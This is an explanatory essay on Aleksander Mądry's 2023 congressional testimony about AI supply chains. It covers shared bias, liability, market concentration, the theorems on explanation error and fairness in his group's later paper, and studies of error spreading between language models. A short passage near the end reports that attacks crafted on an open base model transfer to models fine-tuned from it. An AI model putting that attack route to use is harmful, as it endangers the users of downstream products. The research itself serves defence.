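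Mądry expected very few companies to compete upstream, because it took scarce skills as well as money. According to the House Oversight Committee transcript, Schmidt counted four or five American or British companies with extremely large language models. He also mentioned one at the Chinese company Baidu and another at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Mądry predicted "an almost Cambrian explosion" of start-ups and new uses downstream, a reference to the burst of new animal life about 540 million years ago.

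He supported this by noting that more than 900 organisations in education, manufacturing, finance, retail, health care and government already used OpenAI's base models. In one week in February 2023, Coca-Cola, Spotify and Snap all announced plans to use AI built on OpenAI's systems. These figures are good evidence that many organisations were building on one supplier, but they don't show that other suppliers would be unable to enter the market. For that half of the prediction, he relied on the cost and skills required.

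### One flaw in many products

Suppose the base model has a bias against applicants from a particular high school, perhaps because of a mistake in collecting its training data. Mądry wrote that every product built on the model would likely inherit the bias, so graduates of that school would find it harder to get any job.

A shared mistake is worse than the same number of separate ones. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five reject only about one good applicant in 3,000. If they use the same flawed model, they may all reject the same people, and then one good applicant in five gets no offers. Each employer is as accurate as before, so none would notice the problem from its own records.

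Not every product would inherit the bias. A product that uses the base model only to transcribe interviews might never make a decision based on a school's name, and a developer who knew about the bias could try to remove it through further training.

Merve Hickok warned the subcommittee of a related danger, that organisations might connect their AI systems so that one system's wrong decision became another's input. A person wrongly refused credit might then have trouble renting a home, even if the landlord's software had no flaws.

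In finance, a shared model could cause the damaging herding that Gensler had warned about even when its advice is reasonable for each firm. A more accurate model would not necessarily prevent this.

Mądry also asked what would happen downstream if a base model suddenly went offline, but he didn't answer. An employer could go back to reading CVs by hand if it still had the staff. The company that makes the hiring product would have to switch to another base model and test everything again.

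Cen, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) gave the real example of OpenAI withdrawing Codex, a model for writing computer code, as a service to other developers. Their post, *Downstream AI products benefit (and suffer) from access to upstream AI*, appeared in June in the newsletter *Thoughts on AI Policy*, and Mądry was not a co-author. They added that companies frequently update base models without warning or documentation. Such an update can be harder to deal with than an outage, because the hiring product keeps running and nobody has a reason to check whether it is now rejecting different people.

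### Who is responsible?

Mądry asked what should happen if the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, found that the company's AI hiring policy was discriminatory. The blame might lie with the employer, the seller of the hiring tool, whoever assembled the data, or the developer of the base model. He also asked whether each should have to meet set specifications or tell the others how it designed its part.

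He didn't choose between them, but US law already gives part of the answer. An employer can be liable for a hiring practice that disproportionately excludes people of one race or sex, even unintentionally, unless the practice is necessary for the job. It is less clear whether companies further upstream can be liable. Having gone to a particular high school is not a protected characteristic, so its graduates might have no claim unless rejecting them also excluded a protected group.

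In a more difficult case, Mądry warned, layered AI products might go wrong even though everyone involved had fulfilled their duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take those steps. The person who lost the job would then have been harmed by a product for which nobody was legally at fault.

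### Why AI is harder to build in layers

Conventional software, Mądry wrote, "works well when deployed through many layers". A programmer can build a website on top of a database without knowing how the database works. Mądry gave three reasons why AI is less suited to layering. He explained each in only a sentence or two, without an example, but the hiring product can illustrate all three.

AI systems are not modular, so connecting two of them can change their behaviour unpredictably. Suppose a model that scores applicants was trained on complete CVs, and its maker then connects it to a summarising tool. The scoring model now receives summaries instead, and this distribution shift may reduce its accuracy even though neither model has changed. Even replacing the summarising tool with a better one could make the product worse, if the scoring model had adapted to the old tool's quirks.

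Training data can also overlap without anyone noticing. An employer might buy two hiring tools to check one against the other. If both were trained on the same web pages, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the employer will be wrongly reassured when they agree.

Finally, AI systems don't come with performance guarantees. Someone designing a bridge can look up how much weight each bolt will bear, but nobody can tell the maker of a hiring product how often the summarising tool will leave out something important. If the product depends on three models that are each right 95% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the product will be right about 86% of the time, provided the mistakes are unrelated. In practice, the maker doesn't know how often each model is right, and because of overlapping data it can't assume the mistakes are unrelated.

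Buyers are in a similar position. According to *The hidden fragility of AI supply chains*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most checks on AI suppliers rely on "declarations and good faith" because customers can rarely audit another company's system properly before buying it.

### Does ordinary software have the same faults?

The software supply chain already has several of these problems. RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, describes a 2025 attack known as Shai-Hulud. The attackers compromised a few popular packages in a public registry, where developers download ready-made code, and through them reached many more systems. This resembles the high-school example, except that malicious code spread instead of a bias. When a large cloud provider breaks down, the websites that depend on it go offline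 together. Software licences also commonly disclaim responsibility for faults.

Ordinary software is easier to repair, however. When a package contains bad code, engineers can usually find the lines responsible and publish a corrected version. Each company can then search its own products for the package. A model's bias against a high school can't be traced to specific lines of code. The developer can retrain the model, but that may alter its behaviour on other tasks, and every company downstream would have to test its product again. There is also no reliable way to tell from a finished model which documents it learned from, whereas engineers can at least list the components of a software product.

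Later work supports this part of Mądry's argument. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues argue that AI supply chains lack redundancy (spare parts or suppliers that can take over when one fails) and modularity. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, starts from the position that traditional security measures are not enough by themselves to protect AI.

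Mądry was right that AI is harder to build in layers, but wrong to suggest that layering had been trouble-free before. Regulators and engineers have had decades to work on the older problems, and some of their solutions also apply to AI. For example, a company can keep a second supplier ready whether it is buying cloud storage or a language model.

### Who would control AI?

Mądry's last point about the supply chain was that it would "structure power", by which he meant control over where, when and how people use AI. At the hearing, the Maryland Democrat Kweisi Mfume told the witnesses that what he had heard "scared the hell out of me", then asked Mądry to explain this point.

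Mądry answered by describing the chain again. A few companies could afford to train a large model, others would build on it, and one of these might make a tool for screening CVs. He said that much of the economy would depend on a few critical models, but he didn't say how their owners might use that power. Mfume said "I see" and turned to China's ambition to dominate AI by 2030.

The newsletter series gave a fuller answer. Its first post, *On AI Deployment* (Cen, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023), said that people were arguing about what AI could do and whether its effects would be good or bad, but paying much less attention to which companies were putting it into use and how. Mądry co-wrote this post and the next two, which covered the structure of supply chains and competition among upstream companies. According to the index of Thoughts on AI Policy's *On AI Deployment Series*, he and three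 colleagues followed these on 21 May with a dataset of supply chains for "AI as a service", which customers rent over the internet.

Mądry told the House in March that "only very few companies" would be able to compete upstream. By 1 May, he and his co-authors were more cautious. *Who will provide AI to the world?* (Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues, 2023) says it is too early to tell how competitive the upstream market will be. It opens with 14 March, six days after the hearing, when Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all announced new AI products. It also points out that employees had left OpenAI and Google to found competitors, and that researchers had made a rough copy of ChatGPT by training an open model on text from one of OpenAI's models.

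They considered three things that might still leave a few companies in charge:

- Returns to scale. A toy factory that keeps hiring workers eventually gets less out of each one, which gives smaller rivals a chance. AI developers had not yet seen this happen as they added data and computing power. Nobody knew when it would, so only rich companies could afford to bet that it would not happen soon.
- Data network effects. A product with more users collects more data, which can improve it and attract still more users. For this to shut out rivals, the model has to learn from its users, and it has to improve quickly enough for people to notice. Hopkins and colleagues thought that base models did not yet meet both conditions, since developers were updating them only every few weeks.
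- Platform effects. A company that has adapted its product to one base model's quirks will find it expensive to move to another. This follows from the lack of modularity that Mądry had described to the House, so the same technical weakness that makes products unreliable could also keep customers from leaving.

The group's uncertainty was reasonable. The OECD has since found that companies have repeatedly challenged each other for the technological lead in AI models, but it still sees serious risks to competition in the supply of chips, data and skilled people.

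The June post explains what a dominant base-model company could do, which is what Mfume had wanted to know. In the hiring example, the base-model company could raise its price until it had taken most of the hiring company's profit, or give better access to a rival it preferred. It could also sell its own hiring tool and push its former customer out of business, and its terms of service could make that customer responsible for anything that went wrong. *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, a later law article, also examines how firms might use their strength in one layer to gain power in others, and what could prevent this.

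### How much of the argument was new?

Mądry took the idea of a shared foundation from earlier research, which he cited. In 2021, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford introduced the term "foundation model" in a report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They warned that every model adapted from a foundation model would inherit its defects, which is the principle behind the high-school example.

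The danger of everyone using the same system also had a name, "algorithmic monoculture". Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan had studied it mathematically in 2021, with hiring as one of their main examples. They showed that when several employers switch to the same algorithm, they can make worse hires overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than any employer's old method. Their result is in one way stronger than Mądry's argument, because it does not depend on the algorithm having a fixable flaw. Mądry had used the word "mono-culture" in his forum interview of May 2022, and the June newsletter post lists algorithmic monoculture among the problems that could follow if a few companies controlled the base models.

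The phrase "AI supply chain" was already in use when Mądry told the members that he was describing "what I would call AI supply chain". *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains*, a survey of the research by Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger (2025), includes a 2022 paper on AI supply chains by Nathan and Widder. It also includes a paper from that year in which Engler and Renda discussed how the European Union's planned AI Act should deal with the AI "value chain". Some policy researchers were therefore already asking who should be responsible for what.

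Mądry's contribution was mainly technical. Earlier warnings were mostly about a flaw in one base model, but he argued that the layers would cause trouble even if each one worked acceptably by itself. He specializes in how AI models fail, and he correctly said that academics and policymakers rarely acknowledged this problem. His group later modeled parts of his argument mathematically.

### What counts as part of the chain?

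Researchers still disagree about what an AI supply chain includes. Muldoon and colleagues report in their survey that some writers use the term mostly for software, some for datasets, models and the companies that sell them, and others for cloud computing or data labelling.

The MIT group returned to definitions in a later post, which Thoughts on AI Policy lists as *AI Supply Chains aren't AI Value Chains*. In business, a value chain is usually the series of steps that make a product worth more to the customer, and people study it to see where the profit goes. A supply chain describes who depends on whom. The two can look very different in AI. A free model published by a university may earn nobody any money, so it has little place in a value chain, but hundreds of products could stop working properly if it had a serious flaw.

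Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger want a much wider definition, from raw materials to discarded hardware. They divide the chain into infrastructure, preparation, deployment and electronic waste, and trace each part for ChatGPT. Infrastructure includes mines, chip factories and data centres, which use large amounts of electricity and water. Preparation includes the people who label data, such as workers in Kenya who earned less than $2 an hour marking harmful text for OpenAI. Nearly everything in Mądry's diagram falls under deployment, and the base model at its top appears only after most of this work is done.

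They don't discuss the MIT group's work, but their objection to narrow definitions applies to it. How much the objection weakens Mądry's argument depends on what the group's definition leaves out. Mining and waste do serious harm, but they have little bearing on whether a hiring product treats applicants fairly. A definition that includes them also makes it harder to see what is specific to AI, since mines and landfills serve the whole electronics industry. Mądry's three technical reasons apply only to models and data.

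Mądry's diagram also leaves out data workers, which is a more serious omission. When a developer tunes a model on people's ratings of its answers, the model learns those people's judgments. If the raters have poor instructions or too little time, the model can pick up a flaw that every product built on it inherits. Mądry did, however, list the curator of the data among those who might be to blame for a discriminatory hiring tool.

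Leaving out chips and data centres weakens his argument most, because he was concerned about breakdowns and concentrated power. Three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hold about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing capacity, according to figures that Muldoon and colleagues cite. Nvidia has an estimated 80% to 95% of the market for the most advanced AI chips. An employer might buy hiring tools built on two different base models in case one goes offline, but both models could run in the same company's data centres.

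Sarah Cen, a member of the group who helped Mądry with his statement, has since described the supply chain more broadly. *AI Supply Chains*, a talk she gave later, includes chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD and Intel alongside the companies that develop models.

The wider view also has a practical advantage for governments. Mądry treated dependence on a few suppliers as a danger, but Muldoon and colleagues point out that it also makes regulation easier. A regulator can't easily track thousands of companies that build on base models, but it could keep a register of the most advanced chips because so few companies make them.

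## Can the supply-chain argument be proved or tested by experiment?

Parts of the supply-chain argument can be proved or tested. In October 2025 Mądry and five colleagues published a paper with two theorems and two experiments about AI supply chains. They showed that explanations can become less accurate as they pass from company to company, and that the developer of a base model can limit what others can do with it. Both results come from much simpler systems than ChatGPT. Later experiments with large language models support the worry about shared mistakes, but also show that models further along a chain can correct earlier errors.

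The paper is *AI Supply Chains* (2025), which has the same title as Cen's talk. It is by Hopkins, Cen, Struckman, Ilyas, Videgaray and Mądry, all of whom had worked on the newsletter. It lists Mądry under MIT, although he was at OpenAI at the time. The group is more positive about supply chains than he had been in 2023. They see the growth of supply chains as a sign of a healthy industry, because dividing up the work lowers costs and lets companies specialise.

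### The supply chain as a graph

Hopkins and colleagues describe a supply chain as a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). Each node is a model or a dataset, and an arrow from one node to another means someone used the first to make the second. A model's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing to it, and its ancestors are all the nodes from which a path of arrows leads to it.

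Suppose a company fine-tunes a base model by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The resulting product depends directly on the base model and the new dataset, and indirectly on the base model's own training data. The group leaves computing power for future work, so this example also omits chips and data centres.

They define four problems in terms of the graph:

- Non-modularity. Two different sets of steps along the chain can produce final models that behave identically, so nobody can work back from the product to its ingredients. The group compares this to a blended soup. Modular products are more like Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when someone connects them.
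- Hidden interactions. Suppose a company knows its model's ancestors only up to m steps back. Any interaction between ancestors further back is hidden from it. For example, a company might fine-tune a base model on a dataset without knowing that the dataset's seller took material from the base model's training data. Its product could then be overconfident about whatever the two have in common.
- Dispersed control. Other companies can change a model's ancestors, within m steps, in such a way that nothing the downstream company does to its own part will restore the product's old behaviour.
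- Cycles. A language model writes articles, people publish them online, and the developer collects them to train the next version. The model's writing may become more uniform as a result, though plenty of data from elsewhere would weaken the effect.

The first definition doesn't quite match what Mądry told the House, which was that connecting two AI systems can change their behaviour unpredictably. The formal definition is about tracing where a finished model came from, and ordinary software meets it too. Two programs can sort a list by different methods and give the same result, so nobody could tell from the result which method each one used. Programmers consider this an advantage of modular software, because they can replace one sorting routine with another without changing anything else. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, borrow the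 soup comparison but use "non-modularity" to mean new effects that arise from combining components, which is closer to Mądry's point.

A model can also remain recognizable after fine-tuning. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) describes a test on image models that had gone through several rounds of fine-tuning. Their similarity to the original fell with each round but stayed high enough to distinguish them from unrelated models. A buyer may therefore be able to find out which model a product descends from, even if the seller won't say.

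Hidden interactions are easy to imagine. Model-sharing sites let developers state which base model they used, but this is optional and nobody checks it, according to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026). One such site, Hugging Face, has more than two million models, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research that found the links between models are often implicit and poorly tracked.

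*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) discusses earlier experiments in which one model passed a trait to another through training data that did not mention the trait. This worked only if the two models shared a base model or already behaved alike. A company whose suppliers didn't disclose their base models would have no way to judge whether its own product was at risk.

### Explaining a decision that several companies made

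The first theorem is about explanations that come from measuring a model, which are more trustworthy than a chatbot's own account of its decision.

To make a local linear explanation, a company takes a rejected job application, makes many small random changes to its details and records how the score changes. It then finds the straight-line rule that best fits the results. For example, the rule might add two points for each extra year of experience and subtract five for each gap in employment. The rule holds only for applications very similar to the original.

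In symbols, for a model g and an input z, the explanation is the set of slopes W that makes the average of this quantity as small as possible:

‖g(z + δu) − g(z) − W·δu‖²

Here u is a random change of limited size, and δ scales it down. (Hopkins and colleagues mistakenly print u instead of δu in the last term, which would make the slopes shrink towards zero as the changes got smaller.) Many developers use a tool called LIME, which works roughly this way.

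In the group's set-up, each company can explain only its own model. The last company combines its explanation with those of its suppliers, using the chain rule from calculus. In a simple chain, this means multiplying the models' slopes. Suppose a summarising tool turns each year of experience into two points on a seniority scale, and the hiring model adds three points to the score for each point of seniority. Each year of experience then adds six points to the score. If both companies overestimate their slopes by 10%, the combined figure will be 21% too high.

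The last company could avoid the problem by producing an end-to-end explanation. It would vary the application, run the whole product each time, and fit a rule to the final scores. Hopkins and colleagues set this option aside in a footnote because it can take hundreds or thousands of runs, and the company has to pay its suppliers for each one. They assume that companies would do it only if absolutely necessary.

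A legal duty to explain might well make it necessary. At one cent per run, a thousand runs would cost $10, which is not much for finding out why someone didn't get a job.

### When do the errors grow?

Theorem 1 covers a chain of d companies in a straight line. Company 1 sells the final product and company d is the furthest upstream. Each company's explanation of its own model is the true explanation plus a random error. The proof uses these assumptions:

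1. There is an upper limit, C₁, on the square of how strongly any model responds to its input. There is another, C₂, on the squared size of the true explanation for any supplier's output.
2. The models are smooth, so a tiny change in the input never makes the output jump.
3. Each company's random errors average zero, have the same variance σ², and are independent of one another and of everything upstream.
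4. The error in the combined explanation also averages zero at each stage.
5. Every company's explanation has the same dimensions. This only simplifies the formula.

Let e(1) be the average squared error in the final company's combined explanation, and e(d) the error in the explanation from the company furthest upstream. For very small changes to the input, the theorem is:

e(1) ≤ C₃ᵈ⁻¹ × e(d) + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + C₃² + … + C₃ᵈ⁻²)

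If each model passes on n numbers, then C₃ = C₁ + nσ² and C₄ = C₂ × nσ². Each company multiplies the error it receives by at most C₃ and adds at most C₄ of its own.

The upper limit on the final error depends heavily on C₃:

| C₃ | Chain of 4 companies | Chain of 10 companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 × upstream error + 7 × C₄ | 512 × upstream error + 511 × C₄ |
| 1 | 1 × upstream error + 3 × C₄ | 1 × upstream error + 9 × C₄ |
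| 0.5 | 1/8 × upstream error + 1.75 × C₄ | 1/512 × upstream error + about 2 × C₄ |

Hopkins and colleagues emphasise that a supply chain can amplify errors exponentially as it gets longer, but the limit grows exponentially only if C₃ is greater than 1. At 1, the errors add up. At 0.5, the upstream company's error almost disappears, and adding more companies makes hardly any difference.

C₃ can be below 1 if the models respond weakly to their inputs. A model that halves every difference it receives has a squared response of 0.25, so random error can be fairly large before C₃ reaches 1.

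The group also argues that the error can be as large as the formula allows. Their example is consistent only if each model passes on its input at full strength, so that C₁ is 1. Any random error then makes C₃ greater than 1, but the error can still grow slowly along the chain. If each company passes on 12 numbers unchanged and its slopes are typically off by 0.1, C₃ is 1.12. After four companies, the squared error is about 4.8 times what it would be with one, compared with 4 times if the errors only added up. In a short chain like this, most of the error comes from each company adding its own.

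It is reasonable to assume the errors are independent if they come from random testing. That assumption would fail if all the companies used the same explanation tool and it misled them in the same way.

The group also concludes that a law requiring explanations must either keep supply chains short and narrow or demand more accurate explanations from suppliers as the chain grows. Lawmakers could instead require the last company to test the whole product, which would make the suppliers' explanations unnecessary.

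### Testing the theorem on small neural networks

Hopkins and colleagues tested the idea on computer-generated data, using small neural networks arranged in a tree. Every network received the same original input, a list of 12 numbers standing in for an applicant's details. The final network also received the outputs of several others, each of which received the outputs of several more. The researchers ran 50 trials with 100 inputs each, and varied the tree's depth and its width, meaning the number of suppliers per network.

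For each input, they made one explanation by combining the suppliers' explanations and another by testing the whole system. As the trees became deeper or wider, the two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions. The squared difference between them also grew for typical and worst-affected inputs, but not for the least-affected tenth, where it was tiny.

They then estimated how much effort a rejected applicant would waste by measuring how far the applicant would have to change in the direction of each explanation to reverse the decision. The combined explanation consistently required a bigger change than the end-to-end one, and the gap grew with the depth and width of the tree.

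Much of this is geometry. If an explanation points 60 degrees away from the most direct route to a better score, the applicant has to go twice as far. Still, this is the most useful of the three measurements because it shows how much effort an inaccurate explanation would waste. The applicant might spend a year on a course that barely affects the score. However, the group describes only trends, and because the data is artificial, the distances don't correspond to any real amount of work.

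The set-up may exaggerate the problem. The networks' explanations each came from only 50 or 100 runs, whereas the group considers hundreds or thousands typical, and fewer runs generally mean larger errors. The chain rule as printed also omits the direct effect of the original input on each network. If the group applied it that way, some of the gap came from this omission rather than from the supply chain.

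They point out that the networks' predictive ability doesn't matter here, and that untrained networks would have worked just as well. This is fair if the aim is to show that the two explanations can differ. But the experiment can't show how much they would differ in a real product, because C₃ depends on how strongly the models respond to their inputs, and training changes that.

Large language models fit the theory even less well. A number can be changed slightly, from 5 to 5.1, but there is no equally small step between "managed a team" and "led a team". Changing a word may leave the output the same or reverse it, so the assumption of smoothness fails. A language model may also give two different answers to the same question, so the score could change for reasons unrelated to the change in the application.

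### Does fairness pass down the chain?

The second theorem concerns a base model that its developer has trained to be fair in some respect. Hopkins and colleagues define fairness generally to mean that once you know certain facts about a person, also knowing a sensitive attribute such as their sex doesn't help you predict the model's output. If the definition uses no such facts, it is demographic parity, which requires the model to approve the same share of each group. If the only fact is whether the person is really qualified, it is equalized odds, which requires the model to make mistakes at the same rate for each group.

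They treat a model as having two parts. The first turns the input into a list of features, and the second multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Fine-tuning changes only the weights, so the downstream company can't add features to the ones it received.

Suppose the downstream company makes a medical product. The base model's developer has almost removed the influence of sex, but the company needs some of it back, because some diseases are much more common in one sex. It also has a fairness goal of its own, to treat rich and poor patients alike. Let εₚ be how much the base model's average output depends on sex, and εᵥ the same for the fine-tuned model. Let ηᵥ be how much dependence on income the company will tolerate, and ‖r‖ the overall size of its new weights. Theorem 2 is then:

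(εᵥ / εₚ) × C₅ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ ηᵥ × C₆

The company needs large weights to undo the developer's choice, but its own fairness goal requires it to keep them small. Suppose C₅ is 1 and C₆ is 50. To make the output ten times as dependent on sex, the company needs weights of at least 10. If it sets ηᵥ at 0.1, the weights can't exceed 5. It must either double ηᵥ to 0.2 or accept a product that depends less on sex than it should.

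This theorem is weaker than it looks, because its supposed constants, C₅ and C₆, depend in the proof on how the company distributes its weights among the features. The company may therefore find a combination that satisfies both aims. The outcome also depends on how the developer made the base model fair. If the features contain no information about sex, nobody downstream can recover it, but if they still contain it and the developer's weights merely cancel it out, the company can easily bring it back.

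The accompanying experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset of pictures of land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. The task is to identify the type of bird, and the background serves as the sensitive attribute. The group trained base models under three fairness rules (demographic parity, equalized odds and equal false positive rates) at strengths from 0 to 25.6, and repeated this from 20 random starting points. They then fine-tuned each model under the same range of rules, producing more than 10,000 models in all. Every model was a ResNet18, an image-recognition network with about 12 million parameters, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's.

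Fine-tuning could undo the base model's fairness, whichever rule the group had used and however strongly they had applied it. But the stronger the upstream rule was, the less accurate the fine-tuned models were at the same level of fairness. The upstream rule also affected this trade-off between accuracy and fairness more than the downstream rule did, and using the same rule at both stages brought no consistent benefit.

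Some of the trade-off comes from the dataset. In the group's sample, two-thirds of the pictures with a water background showed a water bird, compared with half of those with a land background. A model that identified every bird correctly would therefore violate demographic parity by about 17 percentage points. It would still satisfy the rule requiring equal false positive rates, because it would have no false positives. Consistent with this, the group found that accuracy was easier to combine with equal false positive rates than with demographic parity.

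The strong influence of the upstream rule is also partly a result of the experiment's design. Fine-tuning adjusted only the last layer of the network, which matches the theorem but gives the downstream company very little freedom. A company that retrained more of the model could probably escape more of the developer's choices. The base model and the product also performed the same task on the same kind of pictures. The group did this to isolate the effect of the upstream rule, but a real base model and a hiring product do quite different jobs.

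These results complicate Mądry's claim that products would likely inherit a base model's bias against one high school, since fairness, at least, is not inherited automatically. He had better evidence that bias is inherited. In 2022 work with Ilyas and other colleagues, he found that biases in image models tend to survive fine-tuning, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes.

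A language model's biases also persist when a company adapts it only by writing instructions. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), researchers at Apple compared models' biases with and without such instructions. The correlation was at least 0.94 for gender, in a task about who a pronoun such as "she" refers to, and at least 0.69 for religion, in question answering. They also tried several instructions meant to reduce bias, but none worked consistently. A hiring product built this way will probably inherit the base model's biases.

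### Tests with large language models

Researchers have since measured how mistakes spread between language models, mostly in multi-agent systems, where several models, or several copies of one model, take on different roles and exchange messages. These systems resemble supply chains, except that one team controls every part. The experiments measure mistakes in answers, not explanations, so they don't test Theorem 1 directly.

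Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) came closest in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They planted errors in the information that agents received and measured how strongly each agent responded. They then combined these responses along the chain, much as the chain rule combines derivatives, and used the result to rank arrangements of agents by how badly the errors would affect the final answer. Their ranking had a correlation of about 0.84 with the true ranking, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the chain's structure. Their method was only slightly better than that one at predicting the size of the effect.

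This is encouraging because testing each component can teach us something about the whole. But Yu and colleagues could see every agent's inputs and outputs while they took their measurements. Neumann and Singh point out that each company in a supply chain usually sees only the part it manages.

The same experiments support Mądry's concern about shared flaws. When every agent using the shared input received the same false information, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it, presumably because the others could outvote or correct that agent.

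A longer chain can produce fewer unsupported claims. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three language models answer a question in turn, each seeing the question and all the earlier answers. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported claims. In chains of three, the score fell from 0.42 to 0.27. A separate score for factual accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.77, partly because the later models removed some true statements along with the false ones. In their equations, errors die away if each model passes on less error than it receives, which is similar to having C₃ below 1.

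Some of the improvement probably came from the choice of models. Judging by the averages, GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment, and Llama 3, which made the fewest unsupported claims, always went last in the chains of three. But Jamshidi and colleagues also tried other orders. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it went last, better than its 0.42 when it went first, so it did benefit from the earlier answers.

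Models in a hiring product may have less chance to correct each other. If a summarising tool leaves out an applicant's best job and the scoring model sees only the summary, the score can't reflect that job. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) considers chains like this, in which no model makes up for an earlier mistake. If an attacker can sometimes fool each model, and the models' errors are unrelated, each added model makes a failure more likely.

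Extra steps can do harm even without an attacker. *Less Is More* (2026) compares designs for a chatbot that answers questions about computer code. With the same model, a version that chose its own tools over several steps was right 25.0% of the time, compared with 58.3% for a simpler design. Accumulating errors would explain the difference, but the experiment didn't separate their effect from that of other problems, such as the chatbot calling tools repeatedly without getting closer to an answer.

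Another recent finding connects Mądry's two main subjects, supply chains and adversarial vulnerability. According to research cited in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, attacks developed on a base model work better against models fine-tuned from it than attacks developed on unrelated models. An attacker could therefore practise on a freely available base model and then attack the hiring products built on it.

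## Has the AI industry developed as he predicted?

The AI industry has broadly developed as Mądry predicted. A small group of companies now supplies AI models to thousands of organisations, and in June 2026 customers suddenly lost access to a leading model. But joining that group was easier than Mądry expected. Courts and lawmakers have since answered some of his questions about who is responsible when AI does harm.

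### A map of 4,520 organisations

Mądry's co-author Sarah Cen has since tried to record who supplies whom in the industry. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 providers of large models. For each provider, they used a program to search Google for news of partnerships, deals and investments in each month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract every relationship described in the results, which came to more than 13,000 documents. After removing organisations that rarely appeared, they had a network of 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

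A link means that documents from a given month describe a certain kind of tie between two organisations, so a lasting relationship counts many times. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, for example, appears in 48 separate months. The researchers checked 50 entries by hand and found 45 fully correct. One treated a settled deal as a proposal, and they couldn't check the other four, for reasons such as a missing web page.

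Google has the most connections, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The chip manufacturer TSMC is furthest upstream, followed by five other suppliers of chips or computing power. US government agencies and companies such as Uber are near the downstream end. This supports the objection that Mądry's diagram started too far down the chain, with the base model at the top.

Cen and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge how far a few companies dominate a market. The index is the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares, so a monopoly scores 1. Dividing 1 by the score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would make a market equally concentrated.

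| Part of the industry | Companies in the map | Equivalent number of equal companies | Share of links held by the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 51 | 80% |
| Chips and computing | 740 | 18 | 86% |
| Models | 1,204 | 28 | 85% |
| Data | 559 | 38 | 71% |

The table is more useful for comparing parts of the industry than for judging the market as a whole. Chips and computing are the most concentrated part. A market with 28 equal competitors would not normally worry a competition authority, but these figures are shares of links, not sales, and the 1,204 companies include customers as well as developers. The researchers expect shares of revenue to be more concentrated.

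Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising even as the network grows. Two of their three measures support this, at least since the end of 2023. The third, the equivalent number of equal companies, has gone up, which suggests concentration is falling. The biggest companies have pulled further ahead of the typical one, but the links are spread over more companies than before.

The researchers also looked for chokepoints, organisations whose failure would affect many others. They used a program to sort the network into clusters of organisations that deal mostly with each other, then counted each organisation's connections outside its own cluster. In chips and computing, Nvidia has 165 and AMD is second with 48. In models, OpenAI has 213, Google 177 and Anthropic 168. A customer unhappy with one model developer therefore has at least two comparable alternatives, while Nvidia has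 no close rival. But the number of connections doesn't measure how hard a supplier would be to replace.

### Why the map favours the companies it started from

Every search included the name of one of the 36 starting organisations, so most of the documents are probably about them. Similarly, mapping a town's friendships by interviewing 36 residents would make those 36 look the most popular.

The fifteen best-connected organisations were all on the starting list. The ranking is a reasonable way to compare the 36 organisations on that list with each other, but it can't show that they matter more than companies nobody searched for. Cen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and hope to add more starting points.

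The result for chipmakers is less vulnerable to this problem, because none of the six companies furthest upstream was on the list. However, a chipmaker that appears only in articles about its customers will look like a supplier, because its own suppliers are missing.

The map also leaves out most customers. It shows OpenAI supplying 852 organisations, either directly or through one intermediary, but Mądry had already cited more than 900 organisations using OpenAI's models in March 2023, and the true number is now far higher. The map is better evidence that the layers exist. For example, it shows ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, using OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft.

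Mądry's group had made a simpler list in 2023 to accompany the newsletter. MadryLab's *AI Supply Chain Dataset* places each company on one of four levels, from computing infrastructure to finished tools, and describes what it sells. About three-quarters of the companies came from an industry survey by the venture capital firm FirstMark, and most of the rest came from lists of promising start-ups.

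The 2023 dataset illustrates a few supply chains but has no column for who supplies whom. It could therefore support Mądry's claim that there were many companies downstream, but not his claim that they depended on the same few suppliers. Comparing its size with the 2026 map's would not show how much the industry has grown, because the newer map also includes governments and universities.

### Did the upstream market stay small?

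Mądry expected very few companies to compete upstream, but Mistral AI, xAI and DeepSeek all started in 2023, after he testified. Each now appears in at least one of the map's two lists of the fifteen best-connected organisations.

He was right about the cost, though. xAI raised $20 billion in a single funding round and is now part of SpaceX. Mistral sold about 11% of its shares to ASML, a Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines, for €1.3 billion. A hedge fund backed DeepSeek. Other companies dropped out, including Inflection and Adept, two of the 36 starting organisations, which lost their founders and many of their staff to Microsoft and Amazon in 2024.

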